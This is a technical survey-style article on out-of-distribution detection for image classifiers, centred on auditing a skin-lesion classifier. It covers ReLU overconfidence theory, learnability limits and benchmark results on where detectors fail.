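When a detector sets its threshold from recent inputs, its error rates depend on how many of those inputs are out-of-distribution. For example, a detector might always flag the highest-scoring 5% of its last 1,000 inputs. If all of them are ordinary lesions, its false alarm rate is 5%, as intended. If 200 are out-of-distribution, it still flags only 50 inputs, so it misses at least 75% of the out-of-distribution ones even if it ranks every input perfectly. More elaborate detectors can also drift or collapse as they update on their own errors.

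Auditing a self-updating detector is difficult because the same image can get different scores on different days, and the auditor's own test images may change the detector. The auditor can check for such changes by submitting the same set of images at the start and end of the audit. If the outputs differ, the measured error rates apply only to the period of the audit and the inputs the detector received during it.

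### What an outsider can recompute

An auditor who can recompute the score can check whether the provider uses the rule it describes, even if the threshold is secret. Suppose the provider returns logits and flags, and says it flags inputs with high energy. The auditor computes the energy of 1,000 images from their logits and sorts the images by energy. If the description is accurate, every flagged image has a higher energy than every unflagged one, and the threshold lies between the two groups. If an image with an energy of −5 passes while one with an energy of −8 is flagged, the detector is using another rule, an undisclosed setting or a threshold that changes.

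This check works for only some families. In the table, "yes" means the outsider can compute the score exactly from unrounded outputs.

| Family | What the provider must hold | From class probabilities | From logits | Settings that stay hidden unless disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, entropy | classifier | yes | yes | threshold |
| Temperature-scaled softmax | classifier | yes, if $T$ is known | yes, if $T$ is known | $T$, threshold |
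| ODIN with pixel changes | classifier with gradients, tuning images | no | no | $T$, $\varepsilon$, threshold |
| Maximum logit | classifier | no | yes | threshold |
| Energy | classifier; class averages if it centres the logits | no | yes, if $T$ and any class averages are known | $T$, class averages, threshold |
| Mahalanobis distance | features, class centres, covariance matrix | no | no | layer, threshold |
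| Nearest neighbours | features, stored training vectors | no | no | layer, $k$, threshold |
| ViM | features, last-layer weights, main directions of the training features | no | energy term only | $D$, $\alpha$, threshold |
| Outlier exposure, logit normalisation | specially trained classifier; outlier images for the former | depends on the score used with it | depends on the score used with it | outlier collection, training settings, choice of score, threshold |
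| Generative models, SITN | separate generative model, calibration images | no | no | model, test statistics, threshold |
| CLIP with class names | image and text encoders, captions | only if the probabilities are CLIP's own | only if the logits are CLIP's own similarities | captions, temperature, threshold |
| Self-updating detectors | current state of the detector, recent inputs | only if the score is a fixed function of them | only if the score is a fixed function of them | update rule, current state, current threshold |

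## Mathematical results on why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs

ReLU networks are a very common kind of neural network that combines linear layers with the function $\max(0,u)$, called the rectified linear unit or ReLU. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that when these networks are used as classifiers, their confidence rises rather than falls as inputs move far enough from the training data.

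### The ReLU theorem

A ReLU either passes a number on unchanged or replaces it with zero. While an input changes without switching any ReLU between these two states, the whole network acts as one linear formula. The space of inputs therefore splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, and in region $r$ the logits are

$$z(x) = V_r x + a_r$$

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $t$. If no matrix $V_r$ has two identical rows, then for almost every $x$ there is a class $c$ with

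$$\lim_{t\to\infty} p_c(tx) = 1$$

"Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it.

The proof has three steps:

1. The points $tx$ form a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves a region can't re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them for good.
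2. In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate as $t$ grows. Because the rows of $V_r$ differ, one class almost always has a higher rate than all the others.
3. The gap between that class's logit and every other logit grows in proportion to $t$. Softmax confidence depends only on these gaps, so it tends to 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 0.5 per unit of distance $d$ from the origin. The confidence is $1/(1+e^{-0.5d})$, which is 0.73 at distance 2, 0.993 at 10 and 0.99995 at 20. If all the training data lie within distance 2, the network's confidence is far higher at 20 than at the edge of its data.

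Temperature scaling can't fix this because it only divides the gap between logits by a constant. With $T = 10$, confidence is 0.73 at distance 20 and rises to 0.993 at 100 and 0.99995 at 200. ODIN's pixel step doesn't help either, since it moves every input towards higher confidence.

The usual scores computed from class probabilities cannot identify these inputs, but scores computed from logits sometimes can, so Hein and colleagues go too far in concluding that no technique operating on the classifier's output can identify them. If the fastest-growing logit increases along the ray, energy falls without limit and the input looks increasingly familiar. If all the logits decrease, energy rises and an energy detector eventually flags the input. A Mahalanobis detector eventually flags it in both cases, because the logit gaps can grow only if the feature vector moves ever farther from the class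 centres. The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues is not guaranteed to flag it, because it scales every feature vector to length one.

### Images have limits, and other networks behave differently

The theorem needs $t$ to grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a mid-grey pixel can only double before it becomes white. The theorem is more relevant to inputs without a fixed range, such as some sensor readings.

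Hein and colleagues tested how much of the problem remains for valid images. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a classifier gave them 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. They then moved the out-of-range pixels back into the valid range. The CIFAR-10 classifier still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the images, and the digit classifier did so for 98.7%. This is an experimental result for those networks and doesn't follow from the theorem.

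*Radial basis function* networks behave in the opposite way. They compute each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training inputs $x_i$:

$$z_c(x) = \sum_i w_{ci}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}$$

Far from all the training inputs, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability near $1/K$. Hein and colleagues prove that every class probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training input satisfies

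$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With three classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this distance is about 2.4. High confidence far from the data is therefore a consequence of the ReLU architecture, and other classifiers can avoid it.

### Attempts to repair ReLU networks

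Hein and colleagues also propose a training remedy that resembles outlier exposure but uses noise instead of unrelated photographs. They make the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result. The simpler version, CEDA, penalises high confidence on these noise images. The stronger version, ACET, changes each pixel of a noise image by at most 0.3 to find the nearby input with the highest confidence, and penalises the confidence there.

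The table gives the average top probability from classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 0.1.

| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other kinds of object) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

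The remedy, ACET, works on noise and carries over to house numbers, but it makes no difference on photographs of other objects, which are closer to what a skin-lesion classifier would face if a patient had a rare lesion. The theorem still applies because the retrained classifier is also a ReLU network. ACET raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

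Another approach averages predictions over many plausible sets of weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) puts a Gaussian distribution over all the weights or only those of the last layer. Far from the data, the averaged confidence approaches a limit below 1.

In the two-class example, suppose the growth rate of the gap is uncertain, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Far from the training data, almost every set of weights gives a confidence near 100%, but 16% of them favour the other class, so the averaged confidence levels off at 84%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that this limit is not necessarily the ideal 50%, and proposes extending the network to correct it.

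### More training data makes parameter uncertainty less useful

The Bayesian repair has a further weakness, which Li and colleagues describe. The uncertainty about a class label has two parts:

$$\text{total uncertainty} = \text{average uncertainty with the weights known} + \text{uncertainty due to the weights}$$

The second part, called *epistemic uncertainty*, is large when plausible sets of weights give different predictions for an input. Many detectors use it as their score, including those that train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. But it shrinks as the training set grows, because more data leave fewer plausible sets of weights.

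In the example above, four times as much training data would typically halve the standard deviation of the growth rate. Confidence far from the training data would then level off at 97.7%, and with sixteen times as much data at 99.997%. If the extra images all show ordinary lesions, a picture of a dog remains just as unfamiliar, but the classifier may be more confident about it. Li and colleagues saw the same trend in a classifier with a Gaussian distribution over its last layer. As they added training data, its detection performance worsened towards that of a network with a single set of weights.

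The argument is weaker when the training data can't determine some of the weights. If a feature is zero on every lesion image, no number of lesion images will determine its weight. An unfamiliar image that activates this feature can still produce disagreement. This helps a detector only if unfamiliar inputs happen to activate such features.

### A perfect density model is not enough

Suppose a provider gives up on classifiers and somehow obtains the exact density $p_\text{in}(x)$ of in-distribution inputs. Let $p_\text{out}(x)$ be the density of out-of-distribution inputs and $\pi$ the base rate. By Bayes' rule,

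$$\Pr[\text{out-of-distribution} \mid x] = \frac{\pi\, p_\text{out}(x)}{\pi\, p_\text{out}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_\text{in}(x)}$$

The in-distribution data determine only $p_\text{in}$. The table varies the other two quantities for the earlier example, in which 3 and −3 have equal density under a standard normal distribution.

| Mean of out-of-distribution inputs (standard deviation 1) | Base rate | Probability at $x = 3$ | Probability at $x = -3$ |
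|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 50% | 98% | 0.03% |
| −2 | 1% | 0.0003% | 36% |

A more accurate density model can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues consider models that have the correct standard deviation but a mean of $\mu$, and flag inputs to which the model assigns low probability. When out-of-distribution inputs are centred on 2, the correct model, $\mu = 0$, has an AUROC of 0.855. As $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, the model fits the data increasingly badly, but its AUROC rises to 0.921, the best any score can achieve here. If the out-of-distribution inputs were centred on −2, the AUROC in the same limit would be 0.079.

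Density also depends on the scale of measurement. If an engineer records $e^x$ instead of $x$, the densities of the inputs that were 3 and −3 are no longer equal but differ by a factor of about 400, although the inputs themselves haven't changed. The ratio $p_\text{out}/p_\text{in}$ stays the same, because the change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor at each input.

The distribution of a single score can also stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes substantially. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on a 2021 result by Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath. Whenever different inputs share a score, probability can move between them without affecting the distribution of scores. For example, suppose inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero and a fault removes the minus sign from every negative input. Half the possible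 inputs disappear, but the density scores have exactly the same distribution as before. The 2025 paper shows that several different input distributions can share the original's score distribution, so no test that uses only the score can distinguish them from the original or from one another, however many inputs an auditor collects.

### When out-of-distribution detection is learnable

These results leave open whether some other method could do better. Fang, Li and colleagues asked when any learning algorithm trained only on in-distribution inputs can succeed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), adds matching results for AUROC.

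In the simplest case there is one known class, and a detector's error is

$$R_\pi = (1-\pi)\cdot\text{false alarm rate} + \pi\cdot\text{miss rate}$$

The algorithm chooses a detector from a set $H$, such as all those that a certain network can represent. Detection is *learnable* for a collection of possible pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data if, for every pair, the algorithm's expected error is within $\varepsilon(n)$ of that of the best detector in $H$, where $n$ is the number of training inputs. The same $\varepsilon(n)$ must work for every pair and shrink to zero as $n$ grows.

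For a single pair with an unknown base rate, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable exactly when

$$\inf_{H} R_\pi = (1-\pi)\,\inf_{H}(\text{false alarm rate}) + \pi\,\inf_{H}(\text{miss rate})$$

for every $\pi$ below 1, where inf means the lowest value that detectors in $H$ can reach or approach. In other words, detectors in $H$ must be able to get both rates close to their minimum at the same time.

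This condition generally fails when the two kinds of input overlap. In the example with means of 0 and 2, flagging nothing gives no false alarms and flagging everything gives no misses, so the right-hand side is zero. But no single detector avoids both errors. At a base rate of 50%, the best threshold on $x$ is 1, with an error of 16%. At a base rate of 1%, the best threshold is 3.3. The training inputs are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't use them to choose between the thresholds.

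Detection is therefore not learnable if the collection contains every possible pair. Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable for sets of detectors with limited flexibility (formally, a finite VC dimension), under mild further conditions that ordinary neural networks meet. For fully connected networks using maximum softmax, temperature-scaled or energy scores, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but for 224 by 224 colour images it has more than 360,000 digits, so no training set could cover a meaningful fraction of them.

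*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the negative result to sets of detectors of any flexibility. If the only assumption is that there is no overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\pi(1-\pi)$ for every pair. At a base rate of 1%, this bound is 0.99%, just below the 1% error of a detector that never flags anything.

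Both papers also give assumptions that make detection learnable.

| Assumption about the inputs | Is detection learnable? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | Fang and colleagues |
| No overlap | not in general | Garov and Chaudhuri |
| Every out-of-distribution input is more than a known distance from all in-distribution ones, which have a known maximum spread | yes | Garov and Chaudhuri |
| No overlap, a known maximum spread of in-distribution inputs, and a known limit on how abruptly one of the two densities changes | yes | Garov and Chaudhuri |
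| Finitely many possible in-distribution sources, with inputs in a limited range | only if, for each source, one detector is close to the best possible on that source and on everything it might meet | Fang and colleagues |

If the maximum spread in the third and fourth rows is unknown, an algorithm can still succeed eventually, but no number of training inputs chosen in advance is always enough.

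A simple algorithm for the third row accepts an input if it lies within the known distance of some training input and flags everything else. It never misses an out-of-distribution input, and false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. But it may need a lot of data. Suppose in-distribution inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and each training input covers a small cube with sides of 0.2. Covering the large cube takes at least 5 training inputs in one dimension and almost 10 million in ten.

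These worst-case results don't show that a particular detector fails on a particular kind of image. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A photograph of furniture is probably far from every familiar lesion image, but a rare lesion may be close to some of them. Fang and colleagues call it an open question whether detecting such similar inputs is feasible.

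### What an audit claim must name

No useful detector has a low miss rate against every possible shift. If it accepts one kind of unfamiliar input, its miss rate on a stream containing only that kind is 100%. A change in the base rate is also enough to make the detector's probabilities miscalibrated.

Confidence calibration has the same limit even when every input belongs to a known class. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, considers production inputs from a region with no training data. Two possible worlds can have the same training data but opposite correct labels in that region, and a learning algorithm produces the same classifier in both. If the classifier's confidence there is 90% and it is right 90% of the time in one world, it is right at most 10% of the time in the other. An auditor who checks only dermatoscope images therefore can't certify the classifier's confidence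 on phone pictures without assuming something about how the two kinds of image are related.

No audit can therefore confirm a claim as broad as "the detector misses at most 10% of unfamiliar inputs". An auditor can test a narrower claim, such as "the detector misses at most 10% of everyday photographs from this collection, and at most 30% of images of these four rare lesion types". A claim about probabilities must also state the base rate. A claim about false alarms doesn't need a list of shifts, but it must specify the in-distribution inputs, including the cameras and patients they come from.

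## Benchmark experiments on where detectors fail

The proofs show that every useful detector misses some kinds of unfamiliar input. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what the proofs leave open, which is the kinds of input real detectors miss and how often they miss them. They take a trained classifier, score test images from the classes it was trained on and images from other collections, and compare the two sets of scores. Collections that resemble the training data are conventionally called "near", and the rest are called "far".

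Many of these experiments use classifiers that sort everyday photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes. Three common sources of unfamiliar images are ImageNet-OOD (photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes), iNaturalist (photographs of plant and animal species) and Textures (close-ups of surface patterns such as stripes).

### Doubt about the label is a poor guide to unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues call building detectors on ordinary classifiers "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". They argue that uncertainty about which label fits an input is different from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. If they are right, detectors that rely on label uncertainty should wrongly flag familiar images that could have several labels and wrongly accept unfamiliar images that look like a clear case of one class.

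To test for the first error, Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the many ImageNet photographs that show several objects but have only one label, and compared them with ImageNet-OOD. Output-based scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A clinic might see the same problem with images that show two lesions of different types.

The second error was easy to produce in a small network. Li and colleagues trained one to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as it gave to real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated them. Large networks made similar mistakes. All the scores based on an ImageNet classifier's outputs did about as well as guessing on the striped images in Textures.

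To see how common such errors are, they tested 14 ImageNet models on all three collections, with thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate. On average, the maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar images, and the maximum logit, entropy and energy scores each missed more than 60%. The rates varied somewhat between collections, with the maximum logit missing 49% on Textures.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in text. They tested BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI collection to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right on 96.3% of test pairs from that collection. At a 5% false alarm rate, its output-based scores missed 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, which is no better than flagging inputs at random. For QNLI, which consists of questions and passages from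 Wikipedia, the miss rates are above 92% in the paper's text but 83% to 88% in its detailed results.

The SNLI result is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. A provider that counts only semantic shift as out-of-distribution could fairly say that the detector was right to accept these pairs.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) examines how well detectors separate unfamiliar images from familiar images that the classifier labels correctly, and from familiar images that it labels incorrectly.

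| Detector | AUROC, unfamiliar images against correctly classified ones | AUROC, unfamiliar images against misclassified ones | AUROC, misclassified images against correctly classified ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

GRAM compares statistics of the features in many layers with those of the training images. Its score carries no information about whether the classifier is right, while the maximum softmax score mostly reflects whether it is. Whether this is a fault in the softmax score depends on what the clinic wants. A doctor may want a familiar lesion flagged if the classifier got it wrong, even though that flag counts as a false alarm. But the provider then shouldn't describe the flag as evidence that the image is unfamiliar.

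### What the features leave out

Detectors that measure distances between feature vectors avoid confusing uncertainty about an input's label with evidence that the input is out of distribution, but they can only use differences that the features record. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

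Li and colleagues built an *oracle* to measure how much information the features of larger networks contain. They trained a linear classifier to separate the feature vectors of ImageNet images from those of one unfamiliar collection, then tested it on held-out vectors. A real detector can't be trained this way, because its provider doesn't know the unfamiliar inputs in advance. Even the oracle made errors on difficult collections. Li and colleagues call its shortfall from an AUROC of 1 irreducible for any detector that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, since a non-linear oracle might find differences that a linear one can't.

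Real detectors did worse than the oracle, and much of the gap came from features irrelevant to the shift. Li and colleagues computed the main directions in which the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs varied, kept between 32 and 256 of them, and used whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed nearly all the gap to the oracle for vision transformers.

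A provider can't use this method, because the best directions depend on which out-of-distribution inputs arrive. For one transformer, the 32 directions that most improved detection on ImageNet-OOD worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist. This fits the learnability proofs, in which the training data alone don't determine the best detector.

Combining features with outputs doesn't reliably help either. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis and maximum softmax scores on the same scale and added them. The sum did better than either score for some models on Textures but had no clear advantage on the other two collections. ViM, the established hybrid, was similarly inconsistent.

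### Where detection works, and what larger models add

Detectors do better on inputs that differ obviously from the training data (far datasets) than on inputs that resemble it (near datasets). *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives benchmark results for ASH, a detector that sets small feature values to zero before computing its score. On an ImageNet classifier, ASH had an average AUROC of 0.957 on far datasets and 0.782 on near ones. On a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector reached 0.930 on far datasets and 0.906 on near ones.

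Larger models and broader training data also help. The table compares two conventional networks trained on ImageNet with a much larger vision transformer trained on 142 million images with the DINOv2 method. It gives the miss rates that Li and colleagues measured at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Model | ImageNet-OOD, maximum softmax | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, maximum softmax | Textures, maximum logit |
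|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 85% | 71% | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| Large transformer (DINOv2) | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

The large improvement suggests that detection from classifiers is not hopeless. Still, the best model in the table misses almost half of ImageNet-OOD, even with its better score. The oracle's AUROC on this model's features was also more than 5 points below perfect, and Li and colleagues found that this gap shrinks very slowly as models grow.

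Broad training can help partly because the model has already seen the test classes. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that some models are trained on before they specialise in the usual 1,000 classes. In a comparison of 54 models, Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply for these models while accuracy barely changed. A provider whose model was trained on a huge collection of web images may therefore report excellent results on everyday photographs. An auditor can infer little from those results about rare lesions, which such collections may hardly contain.

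Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about a set of unrelated images, has a different trade-off. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection improved on most collections with new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. Accuracy fell by more than 10% under covariate shifts, which included pictures of the same classes from other sources and blurred, snowy and heavily compressed images. A provider of a skin-lesion classifier could likewise improve its detection benchmark without noticing that the classifier now makes more mistakes on phone pictures.

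Published results may also make detectors look better than they are. Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, observes that research has concentrated on relatively easy cases. Detection is harder when the unfamiliar classes differ from the known ones only in fine details, or when the training set contains misleading correlations. Both conditions are likely in dermatology.

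### Ink and colour charts on skin images

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors detect objects better when they resemble what the classifier attends to. This is an exception to researchers' usual assumption that an input becomes harder to detect as it gets more similar to the training data. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

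One study trained networks to tell malignant from benign lesions, using about 25,000 images without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. It then tested 40 detection methods on images with ink drawn on the skin or a colour chart beside the lesion. These are covariate shifts, but flagging them is useful because the networks' accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink than on ordinary images, and 9 points lower on those with black ink.

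The lesions were reddish brown on average, and detectors found red ink more easily than other colours. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was about 0.77 for red ink and 0.64 for green, purple and black ink together. It was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink alone. The nearest-neighbour detector, set to a 20% false alarm rate, missed 24% of the images with red ink and 57% of those with other colours.

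Only 22 images had red ink and no other colour. With so few, chance alone could move an AUROC of 0.77 by about 0.12 in either direction. Anthony and colleagues repeated the test with 25 trained networks and report a very small p-value, but they used the same 22 images each time. The repetition shows that the result doesn't depend on one training run, though another 22 images with red ink might still give a different result.

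The colour charts are a better test because there are many more of them. Images with red charts might differ from images with blue ones in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts while keeping their texture. They turned the red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the others the average colour of a lesion.

| AUROC | Red, orange and yellow charts | Recoloured black | Green, blue, black and grey charts | Recoloured like a lesion |
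|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.961 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.913 | 0.859 | 0.906 | 0.890 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.575 | 0.553 | 0.554 | 0.617 |

Five of the six changes go in the predicted direction. The exception is the nearest-neighbour detector on charts recoloured to resemble a lesion, whose average varied a lot between training runs. Colour itself therefore seems to matter, but its effect on the charts is a few points. Nobody recoloured the ink, so the much larger gap for ink could partly reflect other differences between the images.

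An experiment with chest X-rays tests the explanation more directly, because it changes which features the classifier uses. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright on an X-ray, and then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When the researchers darkened the heart in every training image and trained new networks, the AUROC was instead 4.3% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest.

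The evidence from industrial images is weaker. The metal nut set had eight images of each ink colour, and the two colours were almost equally far from the colour of the nuts. The paper also labels blue as the similar colour in one place and black in another.

Across the real skin images, feature-based detectors lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the colour differed from that of the lesions, while detectors based on the network's output lost 1.5. Anthony and colleagues suggest that feature-based detectors lose more because colour varies a lot among ordinary lesion images, so a change of colour moves the feature vector in a direction of high variance, to which the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. Training with randomly altered colours had mixed effects, and the stronger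 version lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

A small gap in detection rates between chart colours doesn't mean that a detector works well. The maximum softmax score has a small gap because it detects hardly any charts of any colour, while the Mahalanobis distance detects nearly all of them.

Even these results are somewhat optimistic. For each kind of artefact, Anthony and colleagues report the settings that detected it best, including which network layer the detector takes its features from. In some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. A provider has to choose one layer before knowing what inputs will arrive, and an outsider can't see which layer was chosen.

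### How the classifier's training changes the ranking

Two providers can use the same detector on the same type of network and get very different results because they trained the classifier differently. Krumpl and colleagues isolated this effect by testing 21 detectors on 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. These methods included distorting or blending the training images, training for longer, and training on inputs designed to fool the network.

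Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers made better detectors, as researchers had often assumed, but only up to the accuracy of the standard recipe, 76.2%. Below that level, accuracy and average AUROC rose together (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above it, the correlation was −0.08, which is too weak to show that extra accuracy generally harms detection but does mean that accuracy is no longer a useful guide. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern across 54 models with many different architectures. The relationship was close to linear at first and became much more variable above about 75% accuracy.

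Krumpl and colleagues then divided the variation in AUROC by its source. The kind of unfamiliar input accounted for 34%. The particular combination of training recipe and detector accounted for 21%, far more than either the recipe or the detector on its own. When they left out the near collections, on which every detector struggled, the combination's share rose to 33%.

Developers usually design and test a detector on networks trained with the standard recipe. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank across the 56 networks. But SCALE and several similar detectors performed at or near their best on the standard network, and their results varied widely on the others. Some modern training recipes compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, which removes the patterns these detectors rely on. GRAM was steadier, with an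 average AUROC only 1.7 points lower than on the standard network.

Pretraining can have a similar effect. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz found that the performance of Mahalanobis detectors can change substantially with a model's pretraining data and how it was fine-tuned.

An auditor therefore can't assume that a provider's detector performs as well as the detector of the same name in a published ranking. *OpenOOD v1.5*, for example, trains its smaller networks in one standard way, using a ResNet-18, cross-entropy loss and 100 passes through the data. A commercial classifier's training is probably more elaborate, and the provider may change it with the next update.

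### How the tuning data change the result

Most detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours or the share of feature values to remove. Researchers usually pick the settings that work best on a sample of out-of-distribution images. Mondal and colleagues tuned several leading detectors on different samples and found that the choice of sample could shift the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate enough to change which detector performed best.

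They then asked how to tune a detector without any such sample. One option is to use images of random noise, and another is to use training images with tiny changes designed to mislead the classifier. Their own method uses only the training data:

1. Remove some classes at random and train a new network on the rest.
2. Treat the removed classes as unfamiliar and look for settings that detect them well.
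3. Repeat this with other random choices of classes, and keep the settings with the best average AUROC.
4. Use those settings with the original network.

A skin-lesion provider could do this by leaving out a few lesion types at a time. The table shows selected results. The VRA and PLF detectors reshape the feature values. VRA has three settings and PLF has seven.

| Detector | Training data | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, tuned on noise | AUROC, tuned on misleading images | AUROC, tuned on removed classes |
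|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | ImageNet | iNaturalist | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ASH | CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| VRA | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| PLF | CIFAR-100 | handwritten digits | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Results in the last row range from chance level to respectable, even though the network, detector and test images are the same. The second row shows that even a detector with a single setting can be sensitive. Removing classes worked best overall for VRA and PLF, but no method was consistently best for the simpler detectors.

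Tuning on a well-chosen sample of unfamiliar images can still work better than tuning on removed classes, at least on a benchmark. For PLF on ImageNet, the average AUROC on far collections was 0.953 with the benchmark's own tuning images and 0.919 with removed classes. But the benchmark takes those tuning images from OpenImage-O, one of its far test collections, which gives the detector an advantage it wouldn't have in a clinic.

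*Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) warned that results in some earlier work may have been overly optimistic because the same validation images were used to choose settings and to build the test sets. An auditor should ask which images a provider used for tuning and whether its test sets include images from the same source.

### From a benchmark table to a claim about production

Suppose a skin-lesion provider shows an auditor a table with an AUROC of 0.95 and an FPR@95 of 20%, and says that the detector runs at a 5% false alarm rate. The table provides almost no support for the claimed false alarm rate. FPR@95, read as a miss rate, is measured at a threshold set to give 5% false alarms on the benchmark's own images, regardless of the threshold the provider uses in its product. The table also doesn't show how a fixed threshold performs over time, and the later section on unlabelled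 production inputs describes a case in which false alarms doubled.

The AUROC says even less about the deployed threshold. If a detector has false alarm rate $a$ and detection rate $d$ at some threshold, then all we know is that

$$d\,(1-a) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - a\,(1-d)$$

At a false-alarm rate of $a = 5\%$, an AUROC of 0.95 is compatible with any detection rate from 0 to 100%. For example, the detection rate is 0 if 5% of the lesion images are very blurry and get the highest scores, pictures of dogs come next, and sharp lesion images get the lowest scores. A random dog picture then outscores a random lesion image 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold set for 5% false alarms flags all the blurry lesion images and none of the dog pictures.

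The same inequality lets an auditor check published figures against each other. For ODIN on red, orange and yellow charts, Anthony and colleagues report a miss rate of 17% at a 20% false alarm rate. This implies an AUROC of at least $0.83 \times 0.80 = 0.66$, but they report 0.60, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong.

Benchmarks also leave out how common unfamiliar images are in the clinic, which affects the share of flags that are correct. The ink test used 2,358 images with ink and 6,316 without, so 27% of its images were out-of-distribution. Li and colleagues found that the maximum softmax score missed 66.5% of unfamiliar images on average at a 5% false-alarm rate. At those rates, 87% of flags would be correct if half the images were unfamiliar, but only about 6% would be correct if 1% of a clinic's images were unfamiliar.

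None of these experiments tests probability calibration, so a provider that turns its scores into percentages needs separate evidence that the percentages are correct.

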